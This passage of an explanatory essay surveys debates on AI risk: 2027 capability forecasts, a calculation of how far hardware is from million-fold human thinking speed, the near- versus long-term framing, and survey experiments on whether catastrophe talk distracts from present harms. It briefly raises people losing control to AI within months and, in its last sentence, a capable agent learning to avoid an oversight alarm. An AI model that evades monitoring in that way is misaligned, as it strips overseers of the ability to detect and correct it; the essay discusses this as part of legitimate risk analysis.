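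A superhuman researcher wouldn't immediately change the physical world. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains an ability, when that ability has effects outside the computer, and when people can no longer change course. Research could therefore accelerate in 2027 while most offices and factories change slowly, and both camps would be partly right. They would still disagree about whether such a system could gain power before the wider economy adopted it. Lifland fears that people could lose control of the future within 3 to 12 months, which leaves very little time for adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can keep even very capable systems from gaining that much power.

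### A million times faster than a person

None of these forecasts requires a mind a million times as fast as a person's. The 2027 forecast starts from research moving 1.7 times as fast as it used to, and Genewein and colleagues project computing power across many systems.

Current hardware is far from a million times the speed of deliberate human thought, which Zheng and Meister put at about 10 bits a second. To reach that speed, a model would have to produce 10 million bits a second. At the earlier estimate of just under four bits per token, that is about 2.7 million tokens a second in a single chain. Cerebras's fastest reported rate for GPT-OSS-120B is 4,400 tokens a second, about 600 times too slow. If that rate doubled every year, closing the gap would take a little over nine years.

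Even then, only the system's writing would be that fast. GPT-OSS-120B can't do everything a person can, and a more capable model would probably be slower.

### Near-term and long-term risks

People who study the effects of AI have often split into two groups, one working on present problems such as bias and privacy and the other on the dangers of much more capable systems. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that the groups should work more closely together, because decisions about today's systems affect how people will handle later ones.

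In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They replaced the single scale with four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future the effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the practical problem is that the near-term and long-term groups caricature each other's work and miss research they could use.

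Recommender systems show why one scale isn't enough. Under the old labels, they could count as "near-term" because they already exist. But if they gradually change people's tastes, the effects could take years to build up, and researchers don't yet know how large they are. The forecast for 2027 could count as "long-term" because it concerns systems that don't exist, even though its date is only a year away.

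*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms could worsen other threats to humanity, even if nobody ever builds a general human-level AI. For example, a society whose members no longer trust the same sources might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper presents its analysis as a first step and doesn't estimate how likely such effects are.

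### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be for people to safely ignore it. Bengio compares the editors' kind of argument to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts.

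Experiments can partly answer whether worry about AI's existential risks crowds out worry about its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

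Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. With about 3,600 people in each experiment, split into three equal groups, the standard error of a comparison between two groups would be about 0.04 standard deviations, so a substantial drop in concern about present harms would probably have shown up.

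Reading a few headlines differs from following years of news, and survey answers don't show how a government spends its money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Ministers have limited time, so attention could be scarcer among them than among survey respondents.

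*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk distracts institutions by making AI seem powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from its harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted the investment and made people worry. It concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, though they might do so without mentioning extinction. Tracking grants, inspectors and new laws over several years would test the distraction claim better than another survey.

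Bengio argues that audits, oversight and tests for harm are useful against both discrimination by today's systems and a catastrophe caused by later ones. The alarm that the Medicare portal lacked might also catch a more capable agent, unless that agent learned to avoid setting it off.
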